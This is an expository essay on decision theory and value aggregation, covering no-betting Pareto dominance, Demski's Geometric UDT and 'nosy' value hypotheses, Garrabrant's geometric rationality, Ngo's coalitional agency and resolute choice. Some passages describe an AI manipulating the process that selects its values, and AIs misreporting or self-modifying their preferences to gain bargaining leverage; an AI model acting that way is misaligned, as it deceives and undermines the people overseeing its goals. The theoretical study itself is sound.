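Requiring people to agree on the probabilities rules out some useful deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but puts up the money in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if they both thought the chance was 90%.

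They therefore propose that a change counts as an improvement if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet and the duel both fail this test. In the cake bet, Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if the chance of rain is above 1/2, and Bob prefers it only if the chance is below 1/2.

The swap between the paperclip maximizer and the lollipop maximizer, the best-known example of updateless trade, passes the test. With the figures used earlier, both agents gain from it under any shared probability of world P between 1/6 and 5/6. Even if they disagreed about the exact probability, the swap would still be more than a bet, because it produces more in total. The test separates such deals from those that only exploit a disagreement.

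The test is harder to apply to people who don't have precise probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that it may then be too narrow. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even when people have the same imprecise beliefs. In their example, two politicians both think the chance of some event could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A reform would give one politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the other the reverse. Without the reform, each gets 0.

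Neither politician will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each finds some probability plausible at which the reform would be better, near 80% for the first and near 20% for the second. If society had to follow them in this, it couldn't endorse the status quo either, even though the reform leaves the two of them with a total of −40 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura solve this by counting this kind of unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake.

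#### Can a probability be mistaken?

The no-betting test depends on a distinction between tastes and beliefs that doesn't appear in the mathematics. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare two people who trade an apple for a banana with two people who bet on the price of oil. Although the same equations describe both trades, they approve of the fruit trade because nobody can be wrong about which fruit they like, and object to the bet because somebody must be wrong about the price of oil. They accept that this distinction would be pointless to anyone who regards probabilities as only part of a mathematical description of preferences.

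Interpreting probability as a measure of caring has a similar effect. If Alice's 90% means she cares mostly about the rainy branch, and Bob's 10% means he cares mostly about the dry one, neither of them is mistaken. Giving her the cake if it rains and him the cake otherwise is then as unobjectionable as the fruit trade. But the change in weights after the observation would favor whoever happened to care more about the branch that turned out to be real, and no longer the better forecaster.

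## What happens when possible values care about each other's worlds?

Critch's machine can respond to the weather and still follow the plan Alice and Bob made in advance, because each observation has its own term in the sum. This works as long as, when it rains, neither of them cares what the machine would have done with the cake in dry weather. But people often care about what happens in other possible worlds. Someone who hates torture may hate it in any world, including one where she would have grown up to approve of it. Values of this kind can leave an updateless agent with no reason to act on what it learns about which values are right.

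Demski's 2025 essay *Geometric UDT* examines the problem for machines that have to learn human values. Someone might want a superintelligent machine to be updateless, so that it has no reason to rewrite itself. They might also want it to learn what people value once it is running, because nobody knows how to write human values down. But learning seems to require updating, which an updateless agent doesn't do.

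### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose the designers have narrowed down what people really value to two candidates, called value hypotheses. In puppy-world people value puppies, and in rainbow-world they value rainbows. The designers give each world a probability of one half. Filling a world with rainbows scores 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies scores 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong one scores 0. The machine can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

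It has four policies to compare, and their average scores depend on how far each hypothesis reaches.

| Policy | Each hypothesis scores only its own world | Each hypothesis scores both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | **100** |
| Make what people in that world value | **95** | 95 |
| Make what people in that world don't value | 0 | 95 |

If each hypothesis scores only its own world, following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth 50. The updateless machine therefore makes whatever people turn out to value. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, had given Demski this calculation to show that the theory doesn't prevent a machine from learning values.

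The last column of the table describes the problem Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which Alex Appel discovered and named. A nosy value hypothesis also scores what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is correct. If puppies are right, puppies count in both worlds, and if rainbows are right, rainbows do. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, because whichever hypothesis is right, the machine would make the right thing in only one of the two worlds. The machine therefore fills the world with rainbows even after it has found out that people want puppies.

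Under nosy values, puppies in puppy-world contribute 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the average, and rainbows there contribute 0.5 × 100 = 50, since rainbow values also score puppy-world. The figures for rainbow-world are the same. The machine knows which world it is in, but this evidence doesn't affect its choice because rainbows score higher in both.

This can happen even when values are only partly nosy. If each hypothesis gives the other world a fraction n of the weight it gives its own, rainbows in puppy-world contribute 50n and puppies contribute 45, so the machine stops making puppies there once n is above 0.9. A larger gap between the two scores would lower that threshold.

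Always making rainbows can also beat following the evidence when only one hypothesis is nosy. If rainbow values score both worlds and puppy values score only their own, it scores 100 to 95. One could reply that nosy values should spread a fixed amount of concern over all the worlds they score. Rainbows would then count for 50 in each world instead of 100, and the machine would go back to making puppies in puppy-world. But if both hypotheses are nosy and both spread their concern, all the contributions halve and always making rainbows again scores higher, by 25 to 22.5.

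*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described another conflict between learning future values and following present ones, which gives agents a motive to manipulate the process that selects their values. In the puppy case, a machine that could turn puppy-lovers into rainbow-lovers would score 100 in either world, instead of averaging 95. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without this motive. Demski's nosy machine doesn't need to manipulate anyone, because it can learn what people value and make rainbows anyway.

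### How a value can reach another world

A utility function can score a world that isn't real. Demski models a world as a complete list of which propositions are true in it and which are false, and a utility function assigns a number to each list. To count puppies, for instance, it could count the locations L for which the proposition "there is a puppy at L" is true. The same function can include uncertainty about values by counting puppies in worlds where people value puppies and rainbows in worlds where people value rainbows.

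The puppy count therefore takes place only in puppy-world. But the list for puppy-world may include facts about what the machine *would* have done in rainbow-world, and the function can count the puppies in those facts too. This doesn't require believing that rainbow-world exists. A good substitute for it inside puppy-world is enough, such as a detailed simulation run to see what would have happened. Mathematics may provide a substitute without a simulation. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe both worlds, or good approximations of them. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds".

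One of Demski's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Someone has nosy values if they care what happens to puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life as a mathematical object, and not only in copies running on actual computers.

Beliefs can have the same effect as nosy values. Suppose you care only about puppies in your own world, but you think that Omega simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys some of your puppies depending on what the machine does there. Then you have a practical reason to care what the machine would do in rainbow-world. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, because the payoff on heads depends on what you would do after tails, but nosy values create this dependence without a predictor.

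Ordinary caution about evidence can look like nosiness. Suppose someone learns that cows can suffer, and says that eating them would be wrong even if she had been told they can't. If she means that her informant might have been mistaken, she is allowing for bad evidence, which can be modeled with hypotheses that each assign value only within their own worlds. Her values are nosy if she would object to eating cows even in a world where different values were right for her.

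A designer could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. Demski suggested calling hypotheses that aren't nosy "nice neighbors", but one reader objected to the name because such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

A year earlier, Demski (2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*) had argued that a machine should be updateful about which of several priors is right, but made no concrete proposal. *Geometric UDT* makes one by treating the value hypotheses as if they were people negotiating over the machine's policy.

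Bargaining requires a disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. Demski uses the policy that an updateful agent would follow, so each hypothesis has more control over that outcome as the evidence for it grows. For example, an updateful agent might pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and act on it. With this disagreement point, a deal gives puppy values at least as much in expectation as an updateful agent would have.

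Many policies may improve on the disagreement point for everyone. To choose among them, Demski uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, mostly out of habit. It selects the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains:

Πᵢ [ E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π_b) ]

Here Hᵢ is a value hypothesis, π_b is the updateful policy, and Πᵢ multiplies together the gains of all the hypotheses. The "geometric" in the name comes from Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, though Demski says the connection is a bit weak.

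A product works better than a sum when the parties' scores have no common unit. Tripling all of one party's scores triples every policy's product, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to one party's scores doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels when you subtract the disagreement point. The two travellers choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could therefore use this rule without agreeing on how to compare their utilities, as long as they knew what would happen if they failed to agree.

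In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, though, no bargain can benefit both hypotheses. The updateful policy gives 90 if puppy values are right and 100 if rainbow values are right. Always making rainbows gives 0 and 200, and always making puppies gives 180 and 0. These three points lie on a straight line, so any policy or mixture that scores higher under one hypothesis scores lower under the other. The remedy returns the updateful outcome of 90 and 100. Strictly, it also allows the machine to make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, since fully nosy values count puppies equally in either world.

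### A swap, and a change of unit

The remedy can help more when each world is better suited to the other world's values. Suppose the two hypotheses are again equally likely and fully nosy. Puppy-world can produce 60 units of puppy value or 120 of rainbow value, and rainbow-world can produce 120 of puppy value or 60 of rainbow value.

| Policy | If puppies are right | If rainbows are right | Average | Average if rainbow scores triple |
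|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Swap: rainbows in puppy-world, puppies in rainbow-world | 120 | 120 | **120** | 240 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 180 | 90 | **270** |

Plain updateless choice selects the swap, which has the highest average. The product rule also selects it, because the swap scores 60 higher than the updateful outcome under each hypothesis, giving a product of 3,600. Each of the other two policies scores lower under one hypothesis than no deal would. An updateful machine would not choose the swap. The swap is the same kind of trade as Ngo's between the paperclip maximizer and the lollipop maximizer, with two hypotheses about one group's values in place of the two agents.

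If we change the unit of rainbow value so that every rainbow score triples, always making rainbows averages 270 and the swap averages 240. Plain updateless choice therefore abandons the swap. Under the product rule, the swap's gains become 60 and 180, and it is still the best policy. If we multiply the rainbow scores by r, plain updateless choice keeps the swap only when r is between 1/2 and 2.

A defender of plain updateless choice could say that tripling the scores changes the machine's goals, so it should change its actions too. This is fair if the designers really care three times as much about satisfying rainbow values. But we can't infer that figure from people's choices, for the same reason that we couldn't infer a common unit for the two travellers. Whoever writes the machine's utility function has to choose the figure, as the ancestor had to choose an exchange rate between lollipops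 and paperclips. The product rule removes the need for that choice, but it ignores any real difference in how much is at stake.

#### An honest prior and a fair one

Any Pareto optimal policy in cases like these also maximizes expected utility under *some* set of probabilities. With rainbow scores tripled, the swap has the highest average score for a machine that puts the chance of puppies anywhere between 60% and about 86%. A machine that follows the product rule therefore acts as if its prior were in that range, though its actual prior is 50%. Demski calls the actual prior the "honest prior" and the one the machine acts on the "fair prior". The honest prior still sets the disagreement point, but Demski avoids using it to choose the policy because it can lead the machine to disregard the correct values completely, even when the evidence for them is overwhelming.

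In this example, a prior of 75% on puppies would cancel the threefold change in the rainbow unit. The fair prior adjusts the machine's exchange rate and doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs. Demski thinks the problem could equally be about which prior is correct, but that question has its own difficulties.

#### Repairs to the formula

The formula should consider only policies that leave every hypothesis at least as well off as the disagreement point does, a restriction that *Geometric UDT* leaves out. As one reader observed, a policy that makes two hypotheses worse off has two negative gains, and their product is positive. In the swap example before the change of unit, a machine that made nothing would give each hypothesis 0 instead of 60. The product of −60 and −60 is 3,600, the same score as the swap. Economists usually include this restriction when they state Nash's solution.

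The result also depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose puppy and rainbow values have one unit of gain to share, with g going to puppy values and 1 − g to rainbow values. The product of their gains is largest when each gets half. If we split the rainbow hypothesis into two identical ones, for red-first and violet-first rainbows that nobody can tell apart, the product becomes g(1 − g)², which is largest when puppy values get only a third. Demski offers another version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. Each half of the split hypothesis then has an exponent of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and puppy values get half, as before.

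Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would bring them above 1 without changing the ranking of policies, so having gains below 1 doesn't affect the choice. The reader who noticed the negative gains also worried that these exponents favor unlikely hypotheses when gains are below 1, since raising such a gain to a small power brings it closer to 1. This makes the factors larger but leaves the ranking the same.

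### Would it be wrong to make only rainbows?

Slepnev thought the machine in the nosy case was right to make only rainbows. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world you are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that this depends on what the even odds represent. If they are the best description of what people want, with half their concern going to puppies and half to rainbows, Demski agreed that the machine should make only rainbows. But the odds might instead be people's degrees of belief about what their true values are, in which case the best outcome for them would be for the machine to maximize their true values, whichever those are. Slepnev asked whether the assumption of nosiness removed this distinction, since people unsure of their values would still be sure that they cared about both worlds equally.

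Demski answered that Geometric UDT is better by your true values, "whatever they are". The figures don't support this if the alternative is plain updateless choice. Making only rainbows gives you 200 if rainbows are right, while the bargain gives you 100. The bargain is better only if puppies are right, when it gives you 90 instead of 0. Demski can say that the bargain never does worse than an *updateful* machine under any hypothesis, though in the nosy puppies case it only matches it.

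The guarantee is the only part of the argument that remains. Filling the world with rainbows would be a catastrophe for people who love puppies, and the machine could have avoided it after three seconds. Demski compares this approach to how some statisticians work: they suppose that a population has some true frequency and look for methods that perform well whatever it is. The guarantee lowers the average score by 5 points, and someone who maximizes expected utility by the honest prior has no reason to accept that loss. Someone else might accept it, either from the sort of caution Rawls and Buchak allow behind the veil or, as Demski suggests, because people can't put exact probabilities on their possible values.

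Demski eventually seemed to accept part of Slepnev's point, writing that the value of having the machine's goals follow ours depends on our values *not* being nosy. So fewer people need the remedy. If you want your values satisfied whatever they turn out to be, they apply only to the world where you hold them, and an agent using the plain theory already learns them. If you want puppies everywhere, even where you would have loved rainbows, you have less ground for complaint when rainbow values also apply to your world.

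Another commenter thought the example misdescribes people. In this commenter's view, people want to follow a good process for working out what to value, rather than assign probabilities to some ideal "right thing", and a well-built machine would follow that process too. This suggestion removes the conflict by giving up the assumption that a prior over finished utility functions can represent uncertainty about values, but it leaves open what makes a process good.

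A simpler fix from the same discussion is to tell the machine to satisfy the values it observes locally, instead of trying to make things right in all worlds. Each hypothesis would then score only its own world. The machine would learn, but in the swap example it would achieve only 60 under each hypothesis when 120 was possible under both. If people's values really were nosy, it would also ignore what they wanted for other worlds.

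### Hypotheses with opposite values

Demski acknowledges a more serious fault in the product rule. If the swap example included two more hypotheses, one that values noise and one that values silence to the same degree, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Even a swap that didn't affect noise would then have a product of 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as no deal, so the rule couldn't favor the swap even though it doubles what the other two hypotheses get. Demski confirmed to a reader that one such pair is enough to cause this failure. Demski also says that hypotheses that are only approximately opposite cause trouble.

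In this example, leaving the noise and silence hypotheses out of the product would help, since the swap doesn't affect them. That doesn't work if every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common when machine learning methods generate the hypotheses. For every hypothesis that assigns value to puppies, another would assign value to having as few puppies as possible. Every policy that was better under one hypothesis would then be worse under another, so all policies would be Pareto optimal, including making nothing.

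Demski suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses broad enough to include human values with very high probability. The policy could then make puppies even though puppies are bad according to one hypothesis. But somebody would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and bargaining among hypotheses was supposed to prevent the machine from ignoring any of them.

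### Dividing worlds by what might matter

Demski's essay *Coherent Care* uses this approach again to explain why someone might refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski divides the possible worlds into groups according to what might matter morally, and treats each group as a party. The agent can average over the possibilities within a group, weighting them by its prior, but it should choose a policy that is Pareto optimal across the groups.

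At one extreme, a single group contains every world. The agent then maximizes one average, which is ordinary updateless choice, and pays Omega. At the other extreme, every fact might matter morally, so each world is its own group. Demski identifies this extreme with fully updateful choice. The heads and tails worlds are then separate parties, and the agent may refuse to pay.

A middle option is for an agent to group worlds by whether puppies or rainbows are right, ignoring how coins land. It would pay Omega, because heads and tails fall in the same group. If it used the updateful policy as its disagreement point, it still wouldn't sacrifice puppy values to rainbow values. Under this proposal, then, an agent can accept gambles about its circumstances without accepting every gamble about what is worth wanting. Its different selves can disagree about which values are right, as long as they are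 all concerned with the same question.

A two-sided version of the mugging shows a gap in the proposal. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. An agent that takes the prediction as settled once it has seen the coin refuses on either result and gets nothing, while one that always pays ends up with $9,900. Paying is better in both branches, so Pareto optimality rules out the updateful policy even when every world is its own group. The finest division therefore leads to updateful choice only when the branches can't all gain from a deal.

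Pareto optimality also doesn't determine whether the agent should pay in the original mugging. Paying is better for heads and refusing is better for tails, so both policies are Pareto optimal. The agent has to refuse only if it adds the other part of *Geometric UDT*, the guarantee that no party does worse than under the updateful policy. Whether heads and tails should each have that guarantee depends on whether how a coin lands can change what is worth caring about, which the agent has to decide before it can divide up the worlds.

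## Must the combined agent maximise a single weighted sum?

Demski's product rule protects value hypotheses that a weighted sum would sacrifice. But an agent that follows such a rule doesn't always rank gambles by expected utility. It can break the independence axiom, one of the four axioms that Harsanyi's theorem requires of society's ranking. Without that axiom, the theorem no longer implies that utilities must be added up.

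### Fair chances

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axiom requires that, for every C and every p above zero,

A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

Your choice between two gambles should depend only on where they differ. Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets this condition, because C adds the same amount, (1 − p) · U(C), to the expected utility of both gambles. Such a person, like the chooser between Dai's apple and orange, also never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes.

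In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Diamond challenged Harsanyi on this point with the case of a single indivisible good. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, but tossing a coin seems better than either, because it gives each of them a chance. A weighted sum ranks all three options equally, since if getting the kidney counts as 1 for each person, every option totals 1. Harsanyi replied that society has to be at least as rational as its members, so it must satisfy independence too.

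A planner who prefers the toss also has to stick to its result. Suppose Ann wins the toss and the planner then considers only the remaining options. Tossing again still seems better than giving her the kidney, and it will after every toss. To stop, the planner has to count the chance Bob had before the toss, even though he lost.

The conflict doesn't depend on equal claims. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) imagine someone who prefers 8 for himself and 5 for another person to 7 each. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether he gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing, or they receive one of those two smaller divisions. He may prefer that division to be 7 each, because the other outcome already favors him so heavily. They prove that any preference of this kind violates independence.

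### The couple who might move to California

Scott Garrabrant, whose work gave Demski's *Geometric UDT* its name, applies this reasoning to a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would go to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they plan to go to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the California branches.

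Garrabrant gives no figures, so suppose Alice scores Atlanta at 6 and Boston and California at 4 each, while Bob scores Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 10.

| Option | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | **8** | **16** |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 12.6 | **36.1** |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | **12.8** | 35.2 |

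The sum is higher for Boston with or without the chance of California, as independence requires. The product is higher for Boston when there is no chance of California, but higher for Atlanta when the city is only the fallback.

The usual argument against such preferences is that someone could exploit them. Before Bob hears about the job, the couple would pay a penny to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta. If he doesn't get the job, a trader offers them Boston again for another penny. They now compare only the two cities, and they accept because Boston scores 16 and Atlanta 6. They have paid two pennies to end up with their original fallback.

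The trade works only if Garrabrant's couple drop the California branches from the calculation once the job has fallen through. They keep those branches in, still compare 36.1 with 35.2, and turn the trader down. The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains this with a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that independence follows if you carry out your plans, which is called dynamic consistency, and your choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The couple meet the first condition but reject the second, so the trader can't make them pay to end up where they started.

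Economists had noticed this gap long before. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Mark Machina's reply that the exploitation argument assumes a separation between branches that these agents reject. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adds that if someone values a prospect in its own right, and not only for its possible outcomes, their behavior in such sequences of choices doesn't show that they are irrational.

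The couple's fairness therefore lasts only if they are updateless. Garrabrant thinks it can last even if they never made the plan. Suppose they had accepted the California job without discussing the other cities, and the employer's money then disappeared. They could still ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, and move to Atlanta.

Being updateless doesn't by itself violate the independence axiom. Dai's agent maximizes expected utility over whole policies, and a reader of *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out that its ranking of policies satisfies independence. Garrabrant goes further than Dai's theory, saying that every argument for utility functions he knows of assumes you stop caring about possible worlds once you observe that they aren't yours, so an updateless agent has no reason to accept those arguments. In the same discussion, Dai recalled that updateless decision theory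 came partly from asking what happens without independence, and that the original post kept expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant calls a ranking of gambles geometrically rational if there are utility functions Uᵢ, with scores between 0 and 1, and probabilities pᵢ adding up to 1, such that the ranking always favors the gamble L with the higher

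G(L) = Πᵢ [ E(Uᵢ | L) ]^pᵢ

The formula first takes the ordinary average of each utility function over the possible outcomes. It then raises each average to the power pᵢ and multiplies the results. Garrabrant's full definition also allows infinitely many utility functions. An ordinary expected utility maximizer is the special case with one utility function. With two parties and equal exponents, the formula gives the same ranking as the product in the table, and it matches the Nash bargaining solution if a score of zero represents no deal.

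In Diamond's case, giving the kidney to either Ann or Bob scores 1^½ × 0^½ = 0. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of ½, so it scores ½. Taking logarithms does not in general turn this agent back into an expected utility maximizer, though *unpacking geometric rationality*, a 2025 explanation of Garrabrant's work, suggests that it would. The logarithm of G is a sum of logarithms of averages, but expected utility requires an average of logarithms, and only the first favors the toss in the kidney case.

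The rule needs no exchange rate between the parties, but it needs a zero point for each. If we add 10 to all of Bob's scores, Atlanta by itself gets 6 × 11 = 66 and Boston gets 4 × 14 = 56, so the couple goes to Atlanta even without the chance of California. *unpacking geometric rationality* treats the choice of zero points as a serious open problem, especially in larger groups, where it is unclear what each member would get if only some of the others cooperated. The agent also has to remember which plan it is carrying out, and discovering a new option can reverse its preference between two old ones.

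The formula also can't express the kind of fairness that requires equal results as well as equal chances. Because it uses only each party's expected utility, it treats luck that the parties share the same as luck that favours one at the other's expense, as Harsanyi's theorem does. Fudenberg and Levine show that any rule based only on individual expected utilities has this limitation.

### Could a weighted sum do the same?

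One reader thought Alice and Bob would do better with insurance. If the job falls through, they could go to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice. With the figures above, Boston gives Bob 3 more than Atlanta and Alice 2 less. If he could transfer 2.5 units to her, both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that people who can make such transfers at a fixed rate should maximize the sum. He had chosen a large decision for his example because adequate compensation might not be possible.

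Another reader wanted to keep the axiom by including the job offer in the description of each outcome. "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" would then be different outcomes, and the couple could score the first above Boston and the second below it. They would then be ordinary expected utility maximizers and would still move to the same places as before.

But their choice also depends on how likely the job was, not only on its loss. With these figures, under the product rule, they go to Boston if the chance of California was below 1/3, go to Atlanta if it was above 2/3, and toss a weighted coin in between. The descriptions of the outcomes would therefore have to include the chance of California as well. *On The Independence Axiom* objects to this sort of defense in general, because if a description can include anything, no pattern of choices could break the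 axiom.

A stronger objection uses the convexity proof behind Critch's theorem, which shows that any Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. If two agents merge and the result isn't Pareto optimal, they could have found a merger that both preferred. So a sensible merger should produce an expected utility maximiser, and the agents need only bargain over the weights.

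The proof applies to each of the couple's choices separately. When Boston and Atlanta are the only options, they prefer Boston, which fits a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is at most 1.5 times Bob's. Their fallback plan fits one only if her weight is at least 1.5 times his. In effect, the product rule gives each person a weight of one divided by that person's expected utility. Alice and Bob therefore count equally when they go to Boston, while Alice counts for about 1.9 times as much as Bob in the plan with California.

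If the couple made one plan at the start that covered every eventuality, they could calculate the weights for that plan and maximize the same weighted sum from then on. An observer who saw only their later choices couldn't tell them from ordinary maximizers. The disagreement is then about whether to fix the weights before the options are known or to let them depend on the options, as fairness seems to require. Weights fixed in advance can't take into account an opportunity that nobody thought of.

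Even with a complete plan, a weighted sum sometimes fails to single out the compromise. Dai gave an example in an earlier mailing-list post. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If they merge into an agent that gives their scores equal weight, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. If the AI with the other goal knows this beforehand, it will refuse to merge. A reader proposed that they toss a coin they both trust, then build an agent that pursues the winner's goal. That agent maximizes expected utility, although the procedure used to choose it does not.

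### Coalitional agency

In 2025 Ngo made a broader case against merging agents into a single maximizer. He wanted a theory of agency that would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. His proposal, "coalitional agency", treats an agent as a group of cooperating and competing subagents, each of which may contain subagents of its own.

Ngo considers two agents who, like Critch's Alice and Bob, value cake in proportion to the amount. A maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to the agent with the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the smallest incentive can make it give everything to either agent. The agents could toss a coin to decide whose utility to maximise, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Ngo's underlying complaint is that once the agents have merged,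 neither has a separate way to protect its interests, which is risky when they can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face.

Commenters replied that agents with linear utilities can both gain from such a merger, much as in the lollipop and paperclip swap. Suppose the merged agent can make 10 cakes for whichever party is easier to supply or 5 for the other, and each party is equally likely to be the easier one. Splitting the resources equally gives each party 3.75 cakes on average, while spending them all on the easier one gives each an average of 5. If the parties care less about each additional cake, a weighted sum will usually still divide the cake, as it did with equal weights when Critch made half a cake worth more than half as much as a whole one.

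Ngo accepted these points and rewrote the passage, but he thought the solution depended on unrealistically good bargaining. He compared a merger to a marriage, in which the partners might achieve the best results if one made all the decisions and gave full weight to the other's interests. The other partner would still object, because the one in charge would have little reason to keep giving those interests full weight. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for a similar reason.

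Parties can also lie about what they want. One commenter suggested that each AI let the other watch while it was rebuilt from source code that both had inspected. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains a readable utility function, which a neural network may lack. Even then, an AI could first change itself to really become furious without cake, and use that to demand a larger share. The commenter thought the negotiators could rely on records of how each AI was trained. Ngo doubted that this would solve the problem, since the skills used to detect deception can also be used to deceive.

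An updateless party would keep its promise after losing the toss, so some of Ngo's difficulties concern how others could know that a party is updateless. But updatelessness doesn't make anyone report their values honestly before the bargain or help the parties list every future decision.

Ngo therefore wants agents to bargain over procedures that are in each agent's interest to follow. His proposals include prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and voting for evaluating plans. A familiar example of such a procedure is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. It guarantees each person at least half by their own measure, and neither has to trust the other's account of what they like. But it doesn't fully reward honesty. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about the icing, she can cut a small piece with slightly more than half the icing,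 which Bob will choose, leaving her nearly all the rest of the cake.

Such a guarantee can also lower both parties' expected gains. In the example where cakes take unequal amounts of resources to bake, dividing the resources equally protects both parties in every branch, but each expects 1.25 fewer cakes than if they trusted the merged agent to favor whoever was easier to supply.

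## Why should someone who has learned the outcome keep to the earlier choice?

Alice and Bob can agree in advance on who gets the cake, and Garrabrant's couple can agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. But a compromise does little good if the person it disfavors abandons it after learning the result. An updateless agent would keep to the agreement, but someone who isn't already updateless needs a reason to.

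### Three ways to treat a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. To see how they differ, suppose Omega explains the rules of counterfactual mugging before tossing the coin.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it, so she plans to pay. After the coin lands tails, she reconsiders, sees that paying would cost her $100 and gain her nothing, and refuses. Omega can predict this refusal, so she would have won nothing on heads.

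A sophisticated chooser works backward from what she expects to want later. She foresees that she will refuse, so she looks for a contract that would force her to pay. If she can't find one, she expects to win nothing.

A resolute chooser sticks to the plan she first judged best. She pays on tails, and therefore collects $10,000 on heads.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Connections* (2012), a chapter of the book's online edition, he describes resolute choice as a solution for agents who evaluate gambles in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory. Garrabrant's couple are agents of this kind, and they are resolute when they turn the trader down.

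According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier apply the same idea to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and the money will be in your account before you have to drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know this at midnight, you can't form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier think it is rational to follow whichever way of deliberating serves you best, so they conclude that you should drink. Many people find this conclusion absurd. Paying Omega is even harder to defend, because the toxin drinker at least has the million dollars.

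Michael Bratman, another defender of sticking to plans, asks whether you would later regret abandoning them. This test gives someone tempted to spend her retirement savings a good reason not to, since she would be sorry when she is old. It gives less support to paying Omega, since a person who refuses on tails keeps $100 and may never regret it.

The encyclopedia's article on decision theory objects that resolute choice makes no sense if it means acting against your own preferences. If you care about keeping to your plans, your scores for the outcomes should already reflect that. Someone who would give up more than $100 to avoid breaking a plan will pay Omega without needing a special theory.

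Resolute choice also leaves out two cases that matter for combining values. In Nesov's version of the mugging, you hear about the game only after the toss, so you have no plan to stick to. And resolute choice doesn't help Ulysses, because the sirens' song changes what he wants. The same problem arises with an ancestor's successors, since resolute choice gives a successor that maximizes lollipops no reason to honor a plan made by an ancestor who cared about other things.

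### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule that doesn't require an earlier plan. It tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do, even if she never thought about it. The rule scores each comprehensive strategy s, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face:

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w)

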